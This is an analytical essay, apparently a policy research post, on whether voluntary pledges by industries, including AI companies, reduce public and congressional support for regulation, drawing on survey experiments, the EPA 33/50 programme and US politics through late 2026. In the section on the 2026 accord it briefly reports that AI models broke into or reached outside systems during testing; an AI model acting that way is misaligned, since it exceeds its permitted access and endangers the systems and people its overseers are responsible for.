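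Among Audubon's affiliates, broad and shallow pledges lowered support for regulation nearly five times as much as narrow and deep ones. This is odd if people care mainly about how much good a pledge does. In Malhotra's packaging example, the narrow and deep pledge has half the makers use 70% recycled plastic, and the broad and shallow one has all of them use 30%. If the makers are the same size and those outside the pledge use no recycled plastic, the narrow pledge brings the industry's average to 35%, slightly more than the 30% under the broad one.

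One plausible explanation is that people want a law partly to constrain companies that won't act on their own. That reason seems to disappear once every company has signed a pledge. If so, an industry that wants to avoid a law would gain more by persuading the last few companies to sign than by strengthening the pledge.

Modest voluntary action also lowered support for regulation among voters and officials, and the effect was again strongest when the whole industry took part. The result for officials matters because a company that can satisfy them may not need to satisfy the public.

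Participants were judging strict regulation, so some who gave lower ratings may have come to prefer a milder law rather than no law. Under a modest pledge by the whole industry, the average Audubon rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. A shift toward a milder law would still be crowding out, but the public would lose less than if no law passed.

### One company acting alone

David Dana and Janice Nadler got a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They studied what happens to support for a law when a company announces that it has already adopted the practice the law would require. The American Bar Foundation's description of the research project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, uses the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Its customers might conclude that companies are dealing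 with the problem and a ban on cages is unnecessary, or that caged hens are a problem serious enough to need a law.

In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that such announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on people's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes an earlier experiment, probably Dana and Nadler's, in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support, particularly among conservatives. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, refers to companies' efforts on those issues.) A conservative who suspects that a rule will hurt business may be reassured to see a large business already following it. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

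This conflicts with the Audubon results less than it first seems to. Malhotra and colleagues also found that action by part of an industry did little to reduce support, and a single company is an even smaller part than half. The larger difference is that Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what the company already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about strict rules that went well beyond the voluntary action. A person can reasonably think that a company's switch to cage-free eggs makes a ban on cages more practical and a ban on eggs less necessary.

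The same AI pledge could therefore raise support for one kind of regulation and lower it for another. If companies promise to publish safety frameworks, voters may become more willing to require one from every frontier developer but less willing to support a bill that would make companies get government approval before releasing any model.

Because politics affects how people respond to a pledge, the average effect can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pledge raises support for a bill by 6 points among the 40% of voters who are conservative and lowers it by 4 points among everyone else. The average stays the same, but the bill gains support in the party blocking it and loses support in the party sponsoring it. That might help the bill in a divided legislature, even though a researcher looking only at the average would report no effect.

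Voluntary action can also affect the same person's support for regulation in opposing ways. Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* describes an American experiment in which participants read about what businesses were doing to limit climate change. Reading this helped make action on climate change more acceptable to conservatives and moderates, but also made them less worried about it, which reduced their support for government policies. Overall, the two effects offset each other.

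### A weaker result on a second try

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result. They also used real company campaigns and proposed laws, whereas earlier work had relied on invented scenarios.

Their first experiment was about Coca-Cola and bottle bills, which charge customers a deposit on each bottle and refund it when they return the bottle. Some participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste. Separately, some were told that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bill, some that it opposed the bill, and the rest nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has taken both sides in different places, so the researchers could describe it as a supporter or an opponent without lying.

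The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for a bottle bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but people weren't meaningfully more likely to follow its advice on the bill. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that safety pledges give AI executives more influence over public opinion of a bill. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it offers little evidence about private meetings with lawmakers.

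The second experiment was designed so that opinions should move easily. It returned to neonicotinoids, which few people have firm views about and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest drop in support for regulation. The voluntary action came from Walmart, with the backing of the environmental group Friends of the Earth to make it more believable. All participants also read arguments against regulation, so that those who wanted to oppose it had a respectable reason.

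Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who read about Walmart's efforts than among people who did not, and about 5 points higher when the researchers compared the same people's answers with and without the information. The researchers consider these differences too small to matter in practice. Participants' other answers suggested that the information had two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to fight the regulation, which was associated with more support for it, but they also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

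The Walmart results are consistent with the earlier finding that narrow action does little, since Walmart is a single company. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the scenario in which the whole industry acts, and their results differed from the earlier team's. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

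Several things could explain the gap between this and the drops of 14 and 20 points. Those drops came from Audubon's affiliates, who care more about the environment than most people and may read a description of an environmental programme more carefully. By the time of the later study, participants may also have assumed that companies were already acting voluntarily. If so, even people who read nothing about voluntary action had it in mind, and the comparison would understate its effect. The study's format is a less convincing explanation. Kim and colleagues compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which might encourage people to stay consistent, but the same format had produced the larger of the two Walmart effects.

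For the general public, 14 points looks like a generous estimate of how much a modest industry-wide pledge lowers support for regulation, and the true figure could be close to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is little basis for the claim that voluntary efforts "necessarily" crowd out public support. They are right, but a critic of AI pledges doesn't have to claim that every pledge has this effect. The criticism holds if industry-wide pledges do, or if pledges lower support among activists and officials. The second team did not study either group separately.

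### Whether people believe the promise

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland, shortly before or after a national referendum on how Swiss companies should behave abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

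This creates some tension between the critics' claims that AI pledges are weak and that they reduce demand for law. The Swiss result suggests that a pledge won't reduce that demand by much if people can see it is weak. The two claims are consistent only if the public trusts weak pledges, so the crowding-out argument depends heavily on the argument about safety-washing.

In all these studies, people only said what they thought of a law, which cost them nothing. In another Swiss experiment, run shortly before a real referendum on a climate law, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) offered some members of a representative sample of 2,051 people the chance to invest money in a climate-friendly fund. If private action on the climate satisfies people's wish to act, those who received the offer should have become less interested in the law.

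*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) found that offering people green investments did not lower their support for regulation, measured by political donations and voting intentions. If anything, support rose modestly. Repeating the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The offer concerned the participants' own investments and involved no promise by an industry, so this is only indirect evidence about pledges. But it counts against the broad idea that any private remedy makes people lose interest in a public one.

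### Fewer inspections and a shelved tax

Experiments can't show what happens when a pledge has been in place for years and officials have got used to working with the companies that signed it. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1991 programme on 17 toxic chemicals, known as 33/50, offers some evidence. The agency invited 10,167 firms, and the 1,294 that accepted (about 13%) accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990. A pledge signed by a small share of companies can therefore cover most of a problem, and the same is true of AI, where a few companies train the most capable models.

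The agency promised to be "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement and those that refused would get no special scrutiny. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, doubted that the agency was neutral in practice. They followed 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 and examined how participation related to pollution, inspections and enforcement under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution.

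The results support the view that regulators scrutinized participants less, that firms joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell in return. There was no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Such customers would have had trouble finding out who had joined, since even researchers had difficulty getting the participants' names. Firms were also more likely to join if they operated in states with more environmentalists, which fits the theory of forestalling.

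A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Firms that inspectors had been visiting unusually often had more reason to join, and those visits might have become less frequent anyway. A firm that pollutes less also needs fewer inspections. Innes and Sam had data on each plant's past inspections, violations and releases, which can be used to account for some of these factors, but firms still chose whether to join.

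Even if the pledge did lead to fewer inspections, the public didn't necessarily lose. Participants cut their releases of the chemicals by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 42.9% for firms that stayed out. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference the programme caused. Innes and Sam cite a 1999 study by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon that found a significant reduction, and a 2007 study by Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna in which the effect disappeared after they allowed for changes over time. Inspectors could sensibly spend their time elsewhere if the programme did reduce pollution, but otherwise the firms got lighter enforcement for cuts they would have made anyway.

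The 33/50 programme suggests that voluntary pledges can cause problems even after a law has passed, if an agency goes easier on companies that have signed them. Critics of AI pledges have mostly worried about laws not passing. Lenient enforcement requires no vote or change in public opinion, and outsiders may not notice it. The agency that ran 33/50 later made such rewards official in another programme, the National Environmental Performance Track, whose members could report less often and received more flexible air permits.

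In 1995 German industry pledged voluntary efforts to protect the climate, and the government then shelved a proposed energy tax. This order of events fits crowding out better than the case of President Clinton's energy tax, which had already failed when the voluntary programmes began. But a German government reluctant to tax industry might have used the pledge as an excuse. In 1999, after a change of government, Germany began an ecological tax reform that included energy taxes, with lower rates for manufacturers. If the pledge delayed the tax, it did so for about four years, and the change of government may have mattered more than what industry promised or did.

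### What people want done about AI

No survey experiment appears to have tested whether an AI safety pledge changes support for an AI law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes one of the closest experiments. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning it could feel things. Some participants then read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards.

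Public support for the company's project differed considerably between people who read that there were no safeguards and people who read nothing about safeguards. But someone can support a project because it has safeguards and still want a law that requires them, so the experiment does not show whether safeguards reduce demand for such a law.

The evidence on how much the public wants AI regulation is better than the evidence on whether voluntary action reduces that demand. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, respondents in every country strongly agreed that AI requires regulation, and support in Britain and the United States was among the highest.

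The survey also included a conjoint experiment, which showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international, so the effect of each feature could be estimated separately. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Putting governments in charge instead of firms made a difference of only about 3 points.

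This helps the critics' case, unlike the headline support for regulation. People seem to care much more about getting safety than about who provides it, so an industry that appears to provide it may satisfy many of them. But the experiment compared kinds of regulation and did not describe a promise that a company can withdraw at any time. People who accept a regulatory scheme run by firms might still reject such a promise.

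The preference for government also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation, while Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents overall didn't mind whether governments or firms regulated AI at work, but they wanted governments to regulate it in policing and warfare. A pledge may therefore replace a law more easily for hiring software than for military AI.

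Trust in the companies probably matters too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation, but the link became insignificant after controlling for how risky people thought AI was. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for perceived risk, and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Trust may reduce support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous, which would explain why the link was not significant in either analysis once perceived risk was held constant.

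If trusting AI companies makes people less afraid of AI, a pledge that increases trust could reduce support for a law, even if it never persuades people that companies should regulate themselves. But these are only correlations. People may instead trust the companies because they already think AI is safe, in which case a pledge that increased trust would not change how dangerous AI seemed.

### Carrying the results over to AI

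Participants in an experiment read about a pledge and give their opinion moments later. Most voters will never read an AI pledge, and those who see a headline about one may have forgotten it by the time a bill comes up. The effect on the general public is therefore probably smaller than in an experiment. Activists and officials are more likely to know what companies have promised and to hear about it repeatedly, so the experiments are somewhat more realistic for them.

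Real pledges also draw responses from campaigners, who can point out what a promise leaves out, and from journalists, who can later report that a company has broken it. The Audubon scenarios told people how many companies were taking part and what they were doing, and readers had little reason to doubt it. With AI, much of the dispute is about whether companies are keeping their promises. The Swiss finding on credibility suggests that a pledge will do little to change people's minds about a law if they distrust AI companies.

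People are less familiar with AI than with plastic packaging, which could make a pledge either more or less likely to lower their support for regulation. They have had less time to form firm views, so a pledge might sway them more easily. They also find it harder to tell whether a promise about testing models or protecting model weights would make them safer, whereas most people can picture a package made of 30% recycled plastic. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where public preferences on regulation have responded strongly to events. A serious AI accident might therefore undo any reassurance a pledge had given.

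The breadth of an AI pledge is also harder to judge. Participants in the experiments were told plainly that all or half of an industry had joined. A voter who sees the heads of several famous AI companies at the White House may assume that the whole industry has signed, even if foreign companies and developers of freely downloadable models have not. Public opinion would depend on how broad the pledge seems, so companies might get much of the benefit of full participation without all of them joining.

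Researchers could test most of this directly and fairly cheaply. Participants would read about a pledge by a few AI companies, a pledge by all of them, or no pledge, and then rate both a bill that makes the pledge compulsory and a stricter one. Researchers could estimate the sample size from the Walmart experiment, where the 3-point difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), so one standard deviation was roughly 21 points. If ratings vary this much, about 770 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect by the usual statistical standard. A much smaller study could detect a 14-point drop.

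Evidence about voters can answer only part of the question, because legislators don't always do what voters want. Lundgren and Tallberg describe American policy as favouring innovation and leaving much to the market, while American respondents put safety first and preferred government control to company control. If the public already wants more regulation than it gets, a slight drop in public support may change nothing. Pledges could have a much larger effect by giving a few undecided legislators a reason to wait.

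## The US Congress and the pledges of 2023 and 2026

When seven AI companies made the first pledge in July 2023, the United States had no law on the safety of frontier AI. In early December 2026 it still had no federal law on the subject. That fits the critics' first premise, but Congress was reluctant to regulate technology companies long before anyone signed an AI pledge.

### From the first pledge to a repealed order

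In October 2023, soon after the companies made their pledges, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order relied on an existing law, so Congress didn't have to vote. The administration then called on lawmakers to write their own policies, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

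In the executive branch, binding rules followed the pledge within about three months. Congress did much less. In 2024, a report by a bipartisan group that Senator Chuck Schumer had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. A House task force also issued a report that year, as WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) notes, but it didn't lead to a statute either.

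President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025, which ended the duty to report test results. He didn't need Congress's approval. If anything had reassured Congress before then, it was more likely the order than the pledge, because the order had legal force.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the new administration's AI policy. It proposed that companies voluntarily share knowledge, and in some cases access to their models, with the federal government. In exchange, the government would use federal preemption to give them relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This was an open offer of voluntary cooperation in return for less regulation, but the regulation was at the state level, and the proposal shows only what one company wanted.

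Congress soon had a chance to grant that relief through Trump's 2025 tax bill, which contained a pause on state AI laws. The pause was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports. The first Senate version would have tied some federal broadband money to states' compliance. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

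Microsoft and Meta had both signed the 2023 pledge, but the Senate still voted against freeing them from state rules. However, the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on frontier safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent of the first Senate version, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and privacy, and a senator could want that without wanting a federal law on dangerous models.

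### Why companies may want a federal law

The dispute over preemption changes what companies gain from delay. In the economists' models of forestalling, a company does best if no law passes, but an AI company that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois may prefer a mild federal law that overrides them all. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argued in March 2026 that companies could not survive under 50 separate frameworks. House Republican leaders have supported broad bans on state AI regulation. Many Democrats oppose such bans, as do Republicans who want to protect states' powers.

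By June 2026 the companies were lobbying for federal legislation. Trump had just signed an order suggesting that they share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that the industry hoped the order would strengthen its case for a broader law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at the Capitol promoting a plan that included mandatory review of models. OpenAI had also moved away from earlier Republican attempts to override state laws and now wanted Congress to build on those laws.

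This fits better with a company that wants a single set of rules, and accepts some duties in return, than with one trying to keep Congress out. A stalled federal bill is partly a defeat for such a company, because the state laws stay in force.

In the same report, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, comes close to blaming a voluntary scheme for the lack of a law. Asked whether Congress could pass something that year, she replied "It's June" and added that before Trump's order, "we were willing to talk". She may have meant that the order had made a deal seem less urgent. But Trump had signed it in private and without notice, so she may just as well have meant that it had damaged relations. In that case the order would have made regulation less likely without reassuring anyone. Neither the economic models nor the survey experiments include this possibility.

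### The terms of the 2026 accord

By September 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into or reached outside systems during testing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a response to those incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six executives who signed alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch on the day of the signing, but neither company signed.

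Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
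3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The layers are sensible, but they depend heavily on the first. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's wording, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, an auditor could approve controls that work as designed but are still too weak. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop or gives the government access to a model.

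The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories suggest that codification may make sense one day, and write that they are committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required".

People can use this promise to argue for or against a law. If companies are going to do all this anyway, a law requiring it should be little extra burden, but it may also seem to add little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology.

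### The order of events in September

The bill with the best prospects was in trouble well before the accord. Three senators were drafting it: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that disagreements over how far the bill should go had returned.

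The draft bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Drawing on reporting by Reuters, Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

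On 16 September, 13 days before the accord, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of passing anything before the November elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the "lame duck", the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress. He wanted to pass a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control.

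At 4:43 am on 29 September, the day of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed this. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that the two parties had not yet agreed on the text.

Later that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz blocked it. According to Roll Call, this happened while the executives were having lunch with Trump. The White House released the accord's text later in the day, so it was probably not yet public when Cruz objected, though he may well have known what was coming.

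| | Accord | Warner's bill | Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Four layers of control and audit | Safety plans, security controls and technical standards | Design products to prevent catastrophes |
| Government access before release | None | At least 45 days | Negotiators disagreed over who runs the tests |
| Enforcement | None | Enforceable standards from a new board in the Commerce Department | Government can block unsafe models |

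Warner's bill would also have made developers report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Under the accord, developers report problems to their own boards.

The blocked request is weaker evidence against the accord than it looks. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties objected that same week to many other bills that colleagues tried to pass in this way, including a long-debated one on children's online safety. Nobody counted votes on Warner's bill, so it is impossible to say whether the accord lost it any.

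### Whether any lawmaker gave the accord as a reason

Cruz objected that the bill would give too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, Roll Call reports, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, described AI as a race with China and warned against legislating hastily. He did not mention the accord in the reasons Roll Call reports.

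House Speaker Mike Johnson came much closer to what critics have in mind, a powerful lawmaker using a pledge to answer calls for a law. Outside the White House, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but he did not commit to a bill or describe what he wanted in future legislation.

But Johnson had given much the same answer two weeks earlier, on 15 September, when he told the leading laboratories to regulate themselves and said they didn't need the government to tell them to slow down. The day before the accord, he told Fox Business Network that the country should not "hyper-regulate" AI because it would then lose the race to China, as The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports. The accord gave him a better argument for a position he already held, and it would matter more if it had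 also given that argument to undecided colleagues.

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, may have had a similar idea. He doubted that one meeting could settle how to regulate AI but thought it could start the process. He thought the industry should work out which self-imposed rules it could operate under, perhaps with some kind of certification, and that state legislatures could learn from the result. This resembles the defenders' baseline effect, although it also lets companies decide what is workable before any legislature acts.

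Democrats cited self-regulation as a reason to pass a law. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of shareholder profit. Andy Kim of New Jersey acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to address the risks but still supported the bill. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called that day for mandatory testing before release.

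Senate Democrats also showed that week that they would reject a voluntary measure even if it was popular. The House had voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would make states consider charging data centre owners for the extra electricity costs they cause. Schumer dismissed it as "optional", and Democrats blocked it. Party politics played a part, since the senator leading the bill was a Republican in a tough race for re-election. Even so, the episode doesn't suggest that a promise without penalties would easily satisfy Democrats.

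### Other reasons for the lack of a law

Trump's opposition to mandates explains much of what happened. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". On the morning of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Trump could veto a bill, and Johnson had largely deferred to the White House on AI. Any binding bill therefore had only a small chance of becoming law that autumn, so the accord could not have reduced that chance by much.

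The election calendar also made a bill less likely. Most members of Congress were leaving Washington to campaign, and many Democrats preferred to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. Semafor had reported that preference in June, before the accord, so the accord can't have caused it.

Neither bill reached the stage at which the filibuster, the Senate rule under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes, could have stopped it directly. But because a Republican bill would need Democratic votes, the rule gave Cruz and Thune a reason to negotiate with Klobuchar. Those negotiations stalled over the testing of models, and preemption was also in dispute. A company's promise to hire an auditor does not settle either issue.

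Johnson, Cruz and Trump all cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate. This argument is stronger against a moratorium, which would stop American developers altogether, than against Warner's bill, which would have required access 45 days before release, but opponents of regulation readily used it against both. They were already making the argument before the accord, and the accord did not weaken or replace it.

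Lobbying is harder to separate from the pledge. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a report in the political newsletter Punchbowl that cited unnamed sources, says that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic stalled the agreement. Anthropic may have wanted a stricter bill, so this doesn't show that it was trying to escape regulation, but it does suggest that one company's views had influence. A lobbyist can cite a pledge in a private meeting to argue that a legal duty is unnecessary, and the senator may never repeat that argument in public.

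A better argument for the critics than the timing of Cruz's objection is that the accord let Trump respond to pressure without accepting a mandate. The summer's incidents had put the White House under pressure to act, and Schumer said the lunch would be a failure without "real guardrails". Had the companies refused to sign, Trump would have had to choose between doing nothing visible and supporting some kind of rule. He might then have given Cruz and Klobuchar room to make a deal.

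That is possible, but little that Trump said or did that month suggests it. The accord resembles President Clinton's climate programmes as Lyon describes them, except that in 2026 much of the resistance to a binding measure came from the president himself.

### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The accord did not take AI off the political agenda before the elections, if that was its purpose.

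It is less clear that voters were asking for laws on frontier AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports. Because the question combined the two, someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the result as being about data centres alone, with 23% calling them crucial and 33% a major factor.

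The evidence on data centres themselves is much clearer. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against them. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres and, by CNBC's count, sided with the industry only once. The accord does not cover electricity or land use, so these votes are a poor test of whether it reassured anyone. Voters were also more concerned about the economy and high prices than about data centres.

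Surveys on AI itself are more useful. In September, 64% of Americans told pollsters from the Associated Press and the research group NORC that AI was developing too fast. In October, after the accord, another survey found that 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to National Law Review. The two questions are too different to show a trend, but most voters still wanted more regulation in the weeks after six companies had promised to regulate themselves.

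### Oversight and proposals for mandatory rules

The new majorities will take over the committees in January 2027 and will have the power to demand documents and testimony. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. For now, companies can decline this request, so it has the same weakness as a pledge.

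Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. She is also reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

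Cantwell's plan and the accord both rely on independent audits. Supporters of mandatory testing and auditing were active before the accord, and nothing suggests that Cantwell took the idea from it. Defenders of pledges could take the overlap as an early sign of the baseline effect, since companies would find it awkward to oppose an audit they have publicly promised. The rest of her plan goes well beyond what the companies promised.

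An Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh television station WPXI in early December describes several bills and drafts but no consensus on what a final law would contain. Lawmakers still disagree about preemption and whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel because it would take work from their own committees. These disputes are now partly among Democrats and have little to do with a voluntary accord.

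The accord also did not protect its signatories from criticism. After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in December about a scandal unrelated to model safety, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. A pledge that depends on trust in a few executives can stop reassuring people for reasons that have nothing to do with its terms.

Trump's veto is likely to remain the largest obstacle until January 2029. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill. A serious accident could also change Republican votes. So could the election results, since Republicans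 now know they may lose seats if they oppose AI regulation.

Preemption has become less likely because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. That makes a federal law less attractive to companies. In 2025 and early 2026 they could hope to accept some federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws, but in 2027 they may face federal duties on top of the state ones. If they now lobby against bills that add little to the accord's terms, that will be evidence that they signed the accord partly to avoid a law.

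### What a delay of months could cost

Events in autumn 2026 give little support to the claim that the accord reduced demand for legislation in Congress. The Senate talks had stalled before the signing, and the lawmaker who relied on the accord most openly already opposed regulation. Lawmakers proposed more mandatory rules afterwards. However, the elections and continuing disclosures of incidents were also increasing demand, which might have risen further without the accord.

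Critics can reply that a pledge can do harm just by delaying a law. Companies release new models every few months, and those released before a law passes don't have to undergo the tests it would have required. Schatz wanted Congress to deal with AI during the lame-duck session. If the accord made even a few senators comfortable with waiting until January, Congress may have lost a chance to act that won't return soon.

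The harm depends on how likely that opportunity was and how soon the next one comes. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill had a 10% chance of becoming law before January 2027 without the accord and a 5% chance with it. If the next Congress would pass a similar bill six months later, the accord causes an average delay of 5% of six months, or about nine days. If vetoes hold up any bill until Trump leaves office two years later, the average delay is a little over a month. These averages are small, but they reflect an additional 5% chance of going up to two years without a federal law, which is a serious risk if the law would have prevented a catastrophe.

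Delay can also change what a law contains. The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the proposals for 2027 mostly leave stricter ones in place. Someone who values the state laws might be glad the talks failed, provided a federal law eventually passes. But the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, and a Democratic majority can't guarantee that power while Trump can veto it.

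The accord may have more influence in 2027 than it had in the month it was signed. Until November, Republican leaders could keep most bills from coming to a vote, so they rarely had to explain their opposition. Trump may now have to veto a safety bill in public, and he could point to the accord as an alternative. If he does, and a few Republicans who might have voted to override him accept that reason, critics will have much more direct evidence of crowding out than they have so far.

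## Why an industry-wide pledge tends to settle at a low standard

Nobody can force a company to sign a voluntary pledge, so a pledge that the whole industry signs can contain only duties that the most reluctant company accepts. The critics' second premise, that pledges set a low standard which stays low, starts from this reasoning. The reasoning is sound, but it applies more to what companies will put in a joint text than to what they actually do.

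### What each extra signature costs

Suppose six companies would accept duties of at most 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2 on some scale of strictness. The stricter the pledge, the fewer of them sign:

| Level of the pledge | Companies that sign | Level times signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |

A pledge that all six companies join sets a standard of 2, while only three would join a pledge set at 7. If the companies are the same size and those outside the pledge promise nothing, the pledge at 7 provides the most total protection. A government that insists on everyone signing loses more than two-fifths of that protection.

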